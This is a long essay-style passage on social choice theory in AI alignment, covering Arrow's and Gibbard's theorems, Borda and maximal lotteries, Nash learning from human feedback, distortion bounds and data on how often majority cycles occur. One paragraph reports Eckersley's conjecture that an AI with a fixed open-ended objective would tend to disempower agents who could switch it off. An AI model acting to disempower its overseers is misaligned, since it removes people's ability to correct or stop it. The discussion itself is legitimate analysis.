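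Split Cycle guarantees only acyclicity, so its result can depend on how the developer compares the responses. In the 23-person profile, it ranked B above C and C above A, but had no strict preference between A and B. It chooses B from all three responses. But if the developer first compares B with C and then compares the survivor with A, C is eliminated before it is compared with A, and both A and B remain. If the developer recalculates Split Cycle for A and B alone, A wins by 12 to 11, so even contraction consistency fails. The difference between broad and narrow versions therefore matters for other rules besides the Borda count.

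Path independence can still lead to an oligarchy. Suppose x wins against y, and y wins against z, on menus of two. On the menu of all three, comparing x and y first leaves x and z, while comparing y and z first leaves x and y, from which x wins. Both routes must give the same result, so x must also win against z. Pairwise choices are therefore quasi-transitive. If they also satisfy independence and Pareto, the rule has an oligarchy by Gibbard's theorem.

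The situation is worse for a chatbot that always returns exactly one response without using chance. Contraction consistency requires the winner among any three responses to beat each of the other two head-to-head, so the contests can't form a cycle. Because there are also no ties, they produce a strict ranking. With unrestricted preferences, independence and Pareto, Arrow's theorem then implies a dictator. The weaker consistency conditions are useful only if the system can select several responses or choose among them at random, which creates other problems.

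Developers have sometimes aimed for full consistency across menus. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and co-authors designed a voting system for dilemmas facing driverless cars, whose options differ each time. Their definition of *stability* is in effect Arrow's Choice Axiom applied to every finite set of options, and they proved that a stable system chooses as if it had one ranking. Under their statistical model of voters, the Borda count and several other rules are stable. But the model gives every option an underlying value and treats the population's preferences as variation around those values, so it assumes away the disagreements that cause trouble here.

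### When the menu carries information

Some violations of consistency are reasonable. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

In one of his examples, a guest takes an apple when there are two in the basket but takes nothing when there is only one, out of reluctance to take the last apple. In another, someone accepts an invitation to tea when the alternative is to go home, but goes home when the host also offers cocaine. The extra option reveals something about the host, so it changes what staying for tea would involve.

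An AI agent could have a similar reason. Suppose it can either book a flight or stop and report to the user, and it books the flight. If it also finds that it can charge the user's card without confirmation, it might stop instead. The third option is evidence that the system is misconfigured, which makes booking riskier. A rule requiring the same choice between booking and stopping on every menu would prevent this caution.

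Describing the options more fully can restore consistency, for example by treating "booking in a normal system" and "booking in a faulty system" as different alternatives. But if any change in the menu can justify a new description, no pattern of choices is inconsistent, so developers need an independent reason to say that the options have changed. In the flight example, the new option gives the agent information about the consequences of booking. When narrow Borda switches from x to y because a filter has blocked z, nobody has learned anything new about x or y.

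Sen also proves an extension of Arrow's theorem that doesn't require any internal consistency of social choice. Conditions on how people's preferences determine choices can lead to an impossibility by themselves. For example, suppose a rule may not choose y from any menu that includes x if a majority prefers x to y. This requirement doesn't compare choices from different menus, but in a Condorcet cycle among three alternatives it excludes all of them. Narrow Borda avoids this because a majority that decides the choice between x and y might no longer decide it once z is available.

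### Drifting through ties

Quasi-transitivity allows ties that a system can't treat as if the responses were equally good. Suppose there are two people, and social preference follows the Pareto extension rule:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | x | z | y |
| Emil | y | x | z |

In the deposit example, x could be a firm letter, z the same letter without a deadline, and y an explanation of the tenant's rights. Both people prefer x to z, so society does too. They disagree about x and y, and about y and z, so those pairs tie.

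A system that starts with x and accepts any replacement that is no worse can move from x to y and then from y to z, because each step is between tied options. It ends up with a version of the letter that both people consider worse than x, although neither step was a loss according to the social preference.

If there were ten versions of the letter, each worse than the last, Dana might prefer all ten to y, and Emil might prefer y to all ten. Two swaps could then take the system from the best version to the worst.

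How often this happens depends on how the system considers replacements. Suppose it repeatedly picks one of the other two responses at random and switches unless society strictly prefers the current one. In the long run, it will show x half the time, y a third of the time and z a sixth of the time. A developer takes a similar risk by releasing a new model whenever testers find it no worse than the previous one.

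The system drifts because it keeps one response and discards the others. This doesn't violate path independence, which applies to the full set of unbeaten responses. If the system kept x when it moved to y, it would reject z, because x beats z. Fixed tie-breaking isn't enough by itself to stop the drift. If the system always breaks ties in the order z, y, x, its choices form a cycle, with x picked over z, z over y and y over x.

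The drift also shows what Arrow's Choice Axiom adds to path independence. The rule chooses x and y from all three responses, but it chooses both y and z when those are the only two, because society's ranking doesn't place y above z. Arrow's Choice Axiom would require it to choose only y from that pair, since it chose y but not z from the larger menu.

### What to do when society is undecided

A simple way to prevent drift is to keep the current response unless society strictly prefers the replacement. If strict preference is transitive, society then prefers each new response to all the previous ones. But the system also keeps whichever of x and y it starts with, so Dana and Emil would each want to set the default, and whoever set it would get the response they prefer.

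*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) lists other things a system could do when it can't determine which option is better: do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, or look for a better one. Eckersley thought that none of these was ideal but that some would work in particular settings.

Doing nothing is a choice, and often a bad one. If Dana and Emil both prefer either answer to no answer, then refusing to answer violates Pareto. Doing nothing makes more sense when the action is hard to reverse, such as sending an email on the user's behalf, and waiting does little harm.

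Asking the user works well if the disagreement is about what that user wants, such as a letter or an explanation. Asking works less well if the disagreement is about effects on other people, because the user then decides for them. It is also tiresome if ties are common, as they are under the Pareto extension rule when many people's preferences count.

Random choice gives Dana and Emil an equal chance without requiring a default. To avoid drift, the system has to draw from all the unbeaten responses at once instead of moving from one tied response to the next. Here it would choose x or y with probability one half each, and never z. Some people will still object to a system that gives different answers to the same question.

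A language model is especially well suited to looking for a better option because it can write one. In this case, it might add to the letter a short explanation of the tenant's rights. If Dana and Emil both like the combined response best, their disagreement about x and y no longer matters. But this takes computation and doesn't always work. If each side thinks the other's answer is false, both may dislike a mixture.

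### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Eckersley went further and argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a utility function at all, or anything else that ranks every outcome. His argument starts from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several plausible principles in this field can't all hold. In the simplest version that Eckersley describes, they lead to a circle:

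1. Take a population whose members all have very high welfare, say 100. Raise them to 101 and add a large number of people at 1. Since everyone has gained and the extra lives are worth living, the result is no worse.
2. Now give the same number of people an equal welfare of 2. If the added group was large enough, greater equality makes this at least as good.
3. Raise everyone to 3. This is better, because everyone gains.
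4. But some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low welfare. If the first population was one of these, it is at least as good as the last, which contradicts the previous steps.

Eckersley responds by letting the objective leave some comparisons undecided. He proves that at least two comparisons in such a circle must then be undecided, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity.

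He also considers an objective that gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. Any definite ranking breaks at least one link in the circle, so the probabilities of breaking the links must add up to at least 1. With n links, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more of being broken. With the four links above, there is always a risk of at least 25 per cent of violating some particular principle, whatever probabilities are chosen.

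Learning from human feedback doesn't avoid this problem if it still produces a complete ranking. Someone who says "I can't decide" may be torn between aims that can't be traded off against each other. Eckersley notes that existing systems usually take this answer to mean that the two options are about equally good, or that the person doesn't know which is better. Recording a conflict between aims as near-equality makes the drift described above more likely.

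His proposal fits moral uncertainty better than disagreement between annotators. He suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI because it depends on preferences that can't be compared between people and on the need to give people a reason to be honest. But ordinary preference data often can't be compared between people because it lacks a common scale, and Arrow doesn't assume a need for honesty incentives. Partial rankings don't avoid the political problem either, because Weymark's theorem shows that they still lead to oligarchies if strict preference is transitive and Arrow's other conditions hold.

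Probabilities cause a different problem if a developer takes them from the shares of people who hold each view. One decision rule Eckersley suggests is to take the action most likely to be best if it leads by a sufficient margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. In the 23-person profile, 8 people rank A first, 9 rank B first and 6 rank C first. If the ranking of a person picked at random stands for the unknown true ranking, B is most likely to be best, at 39 per cent against 35 for A. This is plurality rule, so if the model produces two near-copies of B and B's supporters split evenly between them, A takes the lead. A 60 to 40 split among annotators may also reflect a difference in values, in which case it doesn't mean one side has a 60 per cent chance of being right.

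Eckersley also conjectured, without offering a proof, that uncertain objectives would make powerful AI systems safer. He suggested that a system with no uncertainty about its open-ended objective would almost always try to disempower other agents that might get in its way, whereas an uncertain one would do so only if those agents threatened a wide range of objectives. That exception could be large, because people who can switch a system off threaten almost any objective it might have.

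His more modest suggestion is easier to accept. Systems that learn from sparse pairwise comparisons might aim for transitivity without guaranteeing it, keeping a record of past choices and revising those that later look mistaken. Keeping a record also stops a system from drifting through ties.

### Where a veto helps

The vetoes in Gibbard's theorem only create ties, which leave a dangerous response on the menu. An effective veto has to remove it.

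A developer could let reviewers forbid a short list of outputs, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, and then apply an aggregation rule to the remaining responses. Pareto would also apply only to those responses, so an output could stay forbidden even if every annotator liked it best. Reviewers must not be able to forbid a refusal, since otherwise the menu could be empty.

The number of reviewers needed to block an output matters. Suppose ten reviewers independently examine each output, and each mistakenly objects to 1 per cent of harmless ones and notices 30 per cent of dangerous ones:

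| Objections needed to block | Harmless outputs blocked | Dangerous outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 85% |

The extra false alarms are probably worth accepting when the danger is a mass-casualty weapon, but not when it is a slightly rude answer. If any one of 100 reviewers could block an output, they would block 63 per cent of harmless outputs, so individual vetoes are practical only with few reviewers or a narrow subject. These figures assume that reviewers make errors independently, but reviewers with similar training will often miss the same things.

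People may also use a veto to influence choices between permitted responses. In the first profile of Maskin's example, nobody ranks z first, but forbidding it changes the narrow Borda winner from x to y. The 55 people who prefer y to x would therefore gain by having z declared dangerous. Under broad Borda, the ban would not affect the choice between x and y, as long as the developer kept the scores from before the ban.

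## Can random choice keep independence without an oligarchy?

A language model already builds its responses by random choice, drawing one word or word fragment at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers are therefore training a probability distribution over responses, or a *lottery*, and they could look for the best lottery instead of ranking single responses. Arrow suggested in 1951 that allowing random choice might resolve his paradox.

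### A lottery that nothing beats

Let M(x, y) be the majority margin of x over y, which is negative if y wins. To compare two lotteries p and q, draw x from p and y from q, and take the average margin:

M(p, q) = Σ p(x) q(y) M(x, y).

If M(p, q) is positive, p beats q. A *maximal lottery* is a lottery p with M(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q. It is enough to check p against each single response, because its result against a mixture is a weighted average of its results against the responses in that mixture.

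In the 23-person profile, A beats B by 1, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. Suppose a lottery picks the responses with probabilities a, b and c. It breaks even against A if 7c = b, and against B if a = 3c. Since the probabilities add up to 1, they must be 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C.

| Rival | Margin if lottery picks A | If it picks B | If it picks C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
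| A | 0 | −1 | 7 | (−7 + 7)/11 = 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −3 | (3 − 3)/11 = 0 |
| C | −7 | 3 | 0 | (−21 + 21)/11 = 0 |

The lottery ties with each response. Halpern and colleagues note that the maximal lottery is unique unless the margins contain unusual ties, and that a Condorcet winner gets all the probability. A response that everyone considers worse than another gets no probability, because moving its share to the better response would give a lottery that beats the original. Copies of A would split A's 3/11 without changing the probabilities of B and C.

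The rule also avoids a problem with the Kemeny rule, which picked B in each of two countries but A when they voted together. The maximal lottery gives A 5/15, B 7/15 and C 3/15 in the first country, and picks B for certain in the second. Since the two lotteries differ, the combined group doesn't have to match either one.

### What Brandl and Brandt proved

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, showed that Arrow's conditions lead to this rule if people and society compare lotteries and nobody's preferences over lotteries have to be transitive. They replace transitivity with three milder conditions:

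- Continuity: a strict preference survives a small enough change in the probabilities.
- Convexity: if two lotteries are both better than q, so is any mixture of them, and likewise for "worse".
- Symmetry: the strength of a preference for p over q is the same as the strength of the opposite preference for q over p, with the sign reversed.

Independence means that, for any set of responses, society's comparison of lotteries over that set depends only on how people compare lotteries over it. When the set contains just two responses, this is Arrow's condition.

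Suppose there are at least four responses and people may rank them in any order. "Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences" proves that equal treatment, independence and Pareto can then hold together only if each person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better response when one response is drawn from each. With at least five responses, the only rule that satisfies these conditions adds up everyone's comparisons, counting 1 for a preferred response and −1 for the reverse. This sum is the majority margin, so the best lottery is the maximal lottery.

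A best lottery always exists, even when the majorities form cycles. Suppose two players each choose a lottery, p and q, and the first wins M(p, q) points from the second. The game is symmetric, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each player has a strategy that never loses on average. That strategy is a maximal lottery. A system that must pick one response from a finite list needs acyclic majorities to guarantee an unbeaten choice, but a system that can choose at random doesn't.

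This is also why no oligarchy appears. Gibbard's proof used quasi-transitivity to show that the overlap of two decisive groups is decisive. Here, society's preference between single responses is majority preference, which can cycle. Dana and Emil can settle a pair when they agree, and so can Dana and Farah, but Dana, the only member of both groups, can't settle one alone. The vetoer theorems don't apply either, because they assume acyclicity.

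The Pareto extension rule, which gives everybody a veto, fails continuity. Suppose Dana prefers x to y, and Emil is indifferent between them but dislikes z, so society prefers x to y. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of z to x makes Emil prefer y, and society's strict preference disappears.

### The price of the theorem

The theorem assumes that people ignore how much better or worse one response is than another. Suppose a medical question has a very helpful answer, a mediocre one and a fatal one. Under this assumption, anyone who ranks them in that order prefers a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of the helpful answer and a 49 per cent chance of the fatal one to getting the mediocre answer for certain. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people compared gambles in this way, but it is hard to believe that many patients would.

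If people instead judge lotteries by expected utility, the maximal lottery can violate Pareto. Add a response D to the deposit example, and suppose each person gives the four responses utilities of 10, 9, 8 and 0:

| | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | A | B | D | C |
| Emil | B | C | D | A |
| Farah | C | A | D | B |

A, B and C each beat D by two to one and form a cycle among themselves, so the maximal lottery chooses each of them with probability 1/3. This gives everyone an expected utility of 19/3, or about 6.3, although D would have given everyone 8. Brandl and Brandt show that every rule has this kind of problem, because equal treatment, independence and Pareto conflict when people have expected-utility preferences over four or more alternatives. The exception is when each person only divides the responses into good and bad.

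Independence also protects less than one might expect. It stops opinions about C from affecting the comparison of A and B, but they can still affect how often the system produces each. If the four people with the ranking CAB move C to the bottom, A still beats B by 1, as independence requires. But A is now the Condorcet winner, so its probability rises from 27 to 100 per cent, while B's falls from 64 to zero.

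Removing C from the menu has the same effect. The rule still satisfies both of Gibbard's requirements, independence and fixity, because one social preference over lotteries determines the choice from every menu. It also satisfies contraction consistency, but only for whole lotteries. A filter can block a response that has zero probability in the chosen lottery without changing the system's choice. But if C has some probability, blocking it makes the original lottery unavailable, and the system may choose a very different one.

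Adding C to a menu of A and B raises B's probability from zero to 64 per cent. This violates *regularity*, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely. *Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules* (Peleg and Pattanaik, 1986) covers rules that satisfy regularity, independence and Pareto. One such rule is *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and follows that person's ranking.

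### Random rankings and the power of groups

In *Preference aggregation with randomized social orderings*, Barberá and Sonnenschein (1978) instead have society draw a complete, transitive ranking at random. Independence then requires the chance that x ranks above y to depend only on how people compare x and y. Their theorem assigns each group a power, the chance that society adopts the group's preference when everyone else has the opposite one. Two groups combined have at most the sum of their separate powers.

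A Condorcet cycle shows why the power of two groups combined is at most the sum of their separate powers. Suppose the first group ranks the responses ABC, the second ranks them CAB and everyone else ranks them BCA. Any ranking that puts A above B must also put A above C or C above B, so the chance of A above B is at most the chance of A above C plus the chance of C above B. The first of these chances is the combined group's power, because both groups prefer A to B and everyone else disagrees. The other two are the groups' separate powers, because only the first group prefers A to C and only the second prefers C to B.

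Pareto gives the whole group a power of 1. If 1,000 annotators have equal power, each must have at least a 0.1 per cent chance of overruling the other 999. There is therefore no oligarchy, but every individual sometimes acts as a dictator. Maximal lotteries avoid this because they never draw a social ranking. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, whereas majority preference over single responses agrees with all three.

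Later work strengthens the result. Valenciano and Barbera (1983), in *Collective Probabilistic Judgements*, find a similar limit on combined power when society makes only a random judgment on each pair. *A reexamination of additivity of power in randomized social preference* (2003) shows that if monotonicity and a ban on results fixed in advance replace Pareto, a group's power is exactly the sum of the powers of its parts. According to Sprumont (2025), in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, independence and unanimity essentially characterise random dictatorship.

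For the 23 people, random dictatorship picks A 35 per cent of the time, B 39 per cent and C 26 per cent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* compares a language model before fine-tuning to a random dictatorship in which people who wrote more of the training text are more likely to be picked. The method is dangerous for a deployed chatbot because, if one annotator in 100 ranks instructions for making a weapon first, the system gives those instructions 1 per cent of the time.

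Random dictatorship also can't be computed from pairwise data. As Sprumont points out, every pair splits evenly if half the people rank three responses ABC and half CBA, and also if half rank them ACB and half BCA. Random dictatorship should choose between A and C in the first case and between A and B in the second, but the pairwise data are identical. Maximal lotteries can be computed from pairwise data because they depend only on the margins.

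### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and co-authors introduced *Nash learning from human feedback* in 2023. It replaces the reward model's scores with a model that predicts P(x, y), the share of people who prefer x to y, and looks for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

max over π, min over π′, of Σ π(x) π′(y) P(x, y).

*Jackpot!* proves that, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the solution is a maximal lottery. With n people and ties counted as half, P(x, y) equals ½ + M(x, y)/(2n), so the policy that does best on predicted support also does best on margins. The result still holds if indifferent annotators click at random.

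Nobody can write out the margins for every possible response, so training approximates the solution by self-play. In the version that *Jackpot!* tested, the model generates several responses, and each receives a reward equal to its average support against the others. The model then updates its policy and repeats the process.

Each round therefore uses the Borda count with the model's current output as the reference distribution, so the policy may never settle when preferences form a cycle. But in games of this kind, if the updates are gradual enough, the average of the policies over many rounds approaches the equilibrium even when the individual policies keep cycling. The method therefore returns a mixture of the policies from every round, and a developer who kept only the last policy could get one that behaves quite differently from the mixture.

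### The colour experiments

The experiments in *Jackpot!* used copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and a prompt asking for the model's favourite colour. For each test, the researchers generated 2,048 comparisons, drawing two colours and a simulated person at random each time. They trained one copy with ordinary RLHF and another with self-play.

| Simulated preferences | RLHF | Self-play |
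|---|---|---|
| Two people red, green, blue; three people blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same people, with only red and blue | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| A Condorcet cycle | Green, almost always | Each colour about 33% |

The first two rows are good evidence that self-play finds a Condorcet winner that RLHF misses. The cycle is a weaker test. The researchers gave the self-play policy a bonus for varied output, to encourage exploration, and made 10 per cent of each training batch a uniform sample of the three colours. The correct lottery for a perfectly balanced cycle is also uniform, so the bonus pushes the policy towards the right answer. A cycle with margins of 1, 3 and 7 would have been a better test, because the policy would have had to learn unequal probabilities.

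Self-play was also easier here than it would be in practice, because it used the actual share of people who preferred each colour in the data instead of a learned model, and there were only three answers to explore.

### How much average utility can each method lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the methods by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. The paper assumes that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, choosing x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A higher β means more consistent choices.

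With unlimited data but only one comparison from each user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. Nash learning achieves exactly D. The Borda count, which RLHF follows when nothing holds the policy near the original model, has a distortion strictly greater than D and no greater than D².

| Chance that a user picks their worst response over their best | β | Nash learning | Upper limit for Borda |
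|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose, for example, that β = 4.6 and that 18.7 per cent of users value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the rest value that response at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so no method can pick out that response from the data, although its average utility is 0.187 and the others' is 0.081.

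The proof for Nash learning starts from the fact that its policy gets at least half the support against any permitted rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. A policy with much lower average utility could not get half the support against that rival, because Bradley-Terry choices limit how much support a low-utility policy can get.

RLHF does far worse when a developer collects comparisons on one set of responses but has to keep the policy close to a model that produces different ones. Suppose 96 per cent of users value response c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while 4 per cent value b at 1 and the others at 0. If nearly all comparisons are against c, b wins 4.9 per cent of them and a wins 4.6 per cent, so b gets the higher reward. If the original model hardly ever produces c, RLHF is left with a and b and picks b, which gives an average utility of 0.04 instead of 0.21.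 Nash learning compares only policies close to the original model, so it picks a, which wins 70 per cent of comparisons with b.

Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's loss in such cases can grow exponentially with β, and that it is unbounded if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently. Nash learning keeps the bound D in all these cases. They don't determine how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the original model, so developers who sample that way may not face the exponential loss.

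All of these bounds depend on noisy answers. A user with a weak preference often picks the response they like less, which is how we can infer something about strength of preference from the data. If people answered consistently even when they hardly cared, β would in effect be infinite, and so would D.

### From a fair lottery to one answer

A user receives a single response drawn from the lottery, and an unlucky draw can give them the answer they like least. Over hundreds of minor requests, good and bad draws may roughly even out for each user, but they won't for someone who asks once whether to sue a landlord.

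Two tenants with the same dispute may also get different advice, and a user who dislikes an answer can ask again. In the 23-person example, C has a probability of only 1/11, but someone who asks five times has a 38 per cent chance of seeing it. A developer could make one draw for each user and keep it, so that asking again would not change the result, but the two tenants could still be treated differently. Making one draw for everybody would treat them alike, but an unlucky result would then apply to all users. Under either approach, a lottery would still be unsuitable for choosing between a safe answer and a dangerous one.

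Supporters of random choice often hope it will represent minorities. Sprumont thinks lotteries should reflect the diversity of opinion, so that a response with 40 per cent support against another might appear 40 per cent of the time. Maximal lotteries don't do this. If 51 per cent of people prefer x to y and the rest prefer y, x gets all the probability. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) reports Munos and co-authors' argument that Nash learning can produce more diverse outputs than reward-based training. For the unpenalised method, this holds only when no response beats all the others. The paper also questions whether preparing for the strongest possible opponent is too pessimistic for a language model, which has no opponent in use.

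Low distortion doesn't protect minorities either. If 60 per cent of users value x at 1 and y at 0, and the other 40 per cent value x at 0 and y at 1, always choosing x maximises average utility but gives the 40 per cent nothing. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that Nash learning's guarantee applies to the whole population but not to groups within it. Since chatbots can often see a user's settings and past conversations, the paper considers policies that give different users different lotteries. That would help when people want different answers for themselves, but less when they disagree about what the chatbot should tell everyone.

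A trained model only approximates the maximal lottery, and small errors can matter. If one of the 23 people switches from ABC to BAC, B becomes the Condorcet winner and its probability jumps from 64 to 100 per cent. A developer who misjudges one close majority can cause the same jump. Gölz and colleagues' error bounds shrink with more data, but they depend on how often the rarest response appears in comparisons. Most of a language model's possible responses never appear in any, so the preference model has to estimate most of the margins from similar pairs. Brandl and Brandt's theorem doesn't cover a lottery computed from wrong estimates.

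## How often do the axioms clash in real preference data?

If majorities never formed a cycle, a developer could follow the majority on every pair of responses and get a complete, transitive ranking that satisfies IIA. Arrow's theorem implies that troublesome profiles exist, but not that they are common. The best evidence on how often they occur comes from elections.

### Cycles in elections

In *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) looked for cycles in surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. About 1,730 people per election rated the parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. The researchers turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared every pair of options by majority.

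Only Peru's 2011 presidential election lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle. Even that case is doubtful, because when Barbaro and Kurella redrew the sample 10,000 times, about 70 per cent of the new samples had no such cycle. Cycles can also form among less popular parties, but only five of the 8,099 possible sets of three parties (0.06 per cent) were cyclic.

Many respondents gave two parties the same rating, and such ties make cycles less likely. When the researchers broke the ties by adding small random amounts to the ratings, four elections had cycles in more than 5 per cent of trials.

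Barbaro and Kurella suspect that cycles are rare because voters judge parties largely by ideology. Voters rated a party about 0.46 points lower for each point of distance between them and the party on an 11-point left–right scale. If everyone ranked parties purely by distance along one line, Black's theorem would rule out cycles. But the researchers found too few cycles to test this explanation.

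Small groups voting on other subjects produce more cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, analysed 10,354 nonpolitical polls and found cycles in 17 per cent of those with at least 10 votes, but in only 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300. Annotator panels are usually closer in size to the small polls.

Different rules can choose different winners even when there is no cycle. In the survey on the 2010 Dutch election, the liberal party D66 beat every other party head to head, but it won only 7 per cent of the vote in the election and came sixth.

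Political theorists disagree about how much the rarity of cycles matters. William Riker used Arrow's theorem to attack the idea that laws can express the will of the people, and his critics replied that cycles hardly ever happen. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that this reply fails even if cycles are as rare as the critics claim. The frequency of cycles matters more directly to a developer, because it determines how often majority voting needs repair.

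### Random rankings

Cycles are usually far more common in simulations than in elections. Dougherty and Heckelman (2020), in *The probability of violating Arrow's conditions*, studied three alternatives. Pandit and Cutrone (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, extended their work to six alternatives and up to 10,000 voters. They used two standard models of random preferences. Under *impartial culture*, each person independently picks a ranking, with all rankings equally likely. Under *impartial anonymous culture*, every way of dividing the population among the rankings is equally likely, so lopsided majorities are more common.

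Majority voting violated transitivity in these percentages of the simulated profiles:

| Alternatives | Impartial culture, 3 voters | Impartial culture, 10,000 voters | Impartial anonymous culture, 10,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5% | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 17.1% | 27.4% | 24.1% |
| 5 | 32.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| 6 | 48.9% | 68.6% | 67.1% |

Even the lowest figure for 10,000 voters is about a hundred times the rate that Barbaro and Kurella found among sets of three parties. Impartial culture makes the two alternatives in each pair equally popular on average, so which one wins a majority is random. Real voters share opinions about which parties are good and which resemble each other.

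The figures also depend on how one treats ties. With four voters and three alternatives, the rate under impartial culture rises to 31 per cent, but every violation involves a tie. A strict cycle would need at least nine votes, three for each step, and four voters can supply at most eight. Some of these violations would disappear if only strict preference had to be transitive.

Mossel (2009) proves in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* that, under impartial culture, if a rule for three alternatives satisfies IIA, the chance of an intransitive result stays above some positive minimum, however many people vote. The theorem excludes rules that almost always rank some pair the same way regardless of the votes, and rules that almost always copy one person's ranking.

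### Counting violations of independence

Violations of IIA are harder to count because the condition compares two profiles. For each simulated profile, Pandit and Cutrone took every pair of alternatives, kept the number of people who preferred each one fixed, and generated 500 new profiles at random. If the rule ranked the pair differently in any of the 500, they counted the original profile as a violation.

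With three alternatives and 10,000 voters under impartial anonymous culture, they found violations in 84 per cent of profiles under the Borda count and 76 per cent under Ranked Pairs. With four alternatives, both rates were above 98 per cent. They conclude that majority voting is the least likely of the 13 rules they studied to break Arrow's conditions.

This comparison is unfair to the other rules. Majority voting fails the test only if its result for the actual profile is intransitive, whereas the Borda count fails if it would have given a different answer had people held other opinions.

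The test mostly measures how close the votes are. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A to B. Under the Borda count, the other 40 can outweigh them by ranking C between B and A, which gives B 80 points over A. The majority gives A only 60 points over B if they rank A directly above B. Ranked Pairs also puts B ahead if 40 people rank the responses BCA, 30 rank them ABC and 30 rank them CAB, because B beats C and C beats A by 70 to 30, and both margins are larger than A's 60 to 40 win over B. With three alternatives, both rules can reverse the majority's ranking of a pair whenever the minority is more than a third of the voters.

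A large electorate therefore fails the test under either rule if the vote on at least one pair is closer than two to one. Under impartial anonymous culture, the exact probability of this is 213/243, or about 88 per cent. The gap between 84 and 76 per cent only shows that reversals are easier to find in 500 random attempts under the Borda count.

### Degrees of violation

Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, measure how much a rule's ranking changes when a candidate is removed, instead of whether it could change. They remove each candidate in turn, reapply the rule, and count the pairs of remaining candidates that switch places. A rule scores 1 if no pair ever switches and 0 if every removal reverses the whole ranking.

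Arrow's condition doesn't directly cover removing candidates, but this is still a fair test of the Borda count, because removing a candidate has the same effect on the order of the others as having everyone rank that candidate last.

A second score measures how well a rule respects majorities. It is based on the pair whose social order has the least support among voters. If M is the share of voters who support that order, the score is M/(1 − M) when M is below one half and 1 otherwise. Sana and colleagues present this as an extension of Arrow's unanimity condition, since the score is zero exactly when a rule overrides a unanimous preference.

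They applied both scores to 1,070 Scottish local elections. In one ward in Renfrewshire in 2022, there were five candidates. Each removal leaves four candidates and six pairs, so there are 30 chances for a pair to switch. The scores imply these numbers of switches:

| Rule | Pairs that switched, out of 30 | Stability score | Majority score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One point for each of a voter's top two | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
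| One point for each of a voter's top three | 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Plurality | 6 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Single transferable vote | 8 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The single transferable vote, which Scotland uses, eliminates weak candidates and transfers their votes. A majority score of 0.44 means that, for at least one pair of candidates, only about 31 per cent of voters agreed with the order.

Across the full dataset, the Borda count most often had the highest score on both measures. It also did well on simulated profiles from a model based on Bradley-Terry. So although the Borda count violates IIA in principle, its rankings in real elections change fairly little when a candidate drops out.

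However, Sana and colleagues didn't test any rule that follows majorities whenever they are consistent, such as the Kemeny rule or Ranked Pairs. In the Renfrewshire election, the Borda ranking agreed with every majority, so there was no cycle. Either rule would have scored 1.00 on both measures, because removing a candidate doesn't change the majorities between the others. If cycles are as rare in Scottish wards as in national elections, these rules would match or beat the Borda count in almost every ward.

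Scottish ballots are also incomplete. Voters often rank only as many candidates as there are seats, and this version of the Borda count gives no points to candidates they leave out.

### How much welfare does independence cost?

Maskin defended the Borda count by arguing that other alternatives reveal how strongly people prefer x to y. Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński (2024), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion*, test how useful this information is. They give each simulated voter a utility for each alternative. For any pair, they divide the total utility of the better alternative by that of the one the rule ranks higher. This ratio, the *pairwise distortion*, is 1 if the rule gets the pair right.

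The experiments used 30 voters and up to 15 alternatives. One test used random utilities, and another used real ratings of 16 bars by 95 people. A third test placed voters and alternatives at random points in a two-dimensional space. It used distance instead of utilities, so an alternative was worse for a voter the farther away it was.

Majority voting uses only people's comparisons of x and y, so its average distortion stayed the same as the number of alternatives grew. The Borda count and the Copeland rule did better than majority voting and improved with more alternatives. Plurality did worse than majority voting, and got worse with more alternatives, because it uses only each person's favourite.

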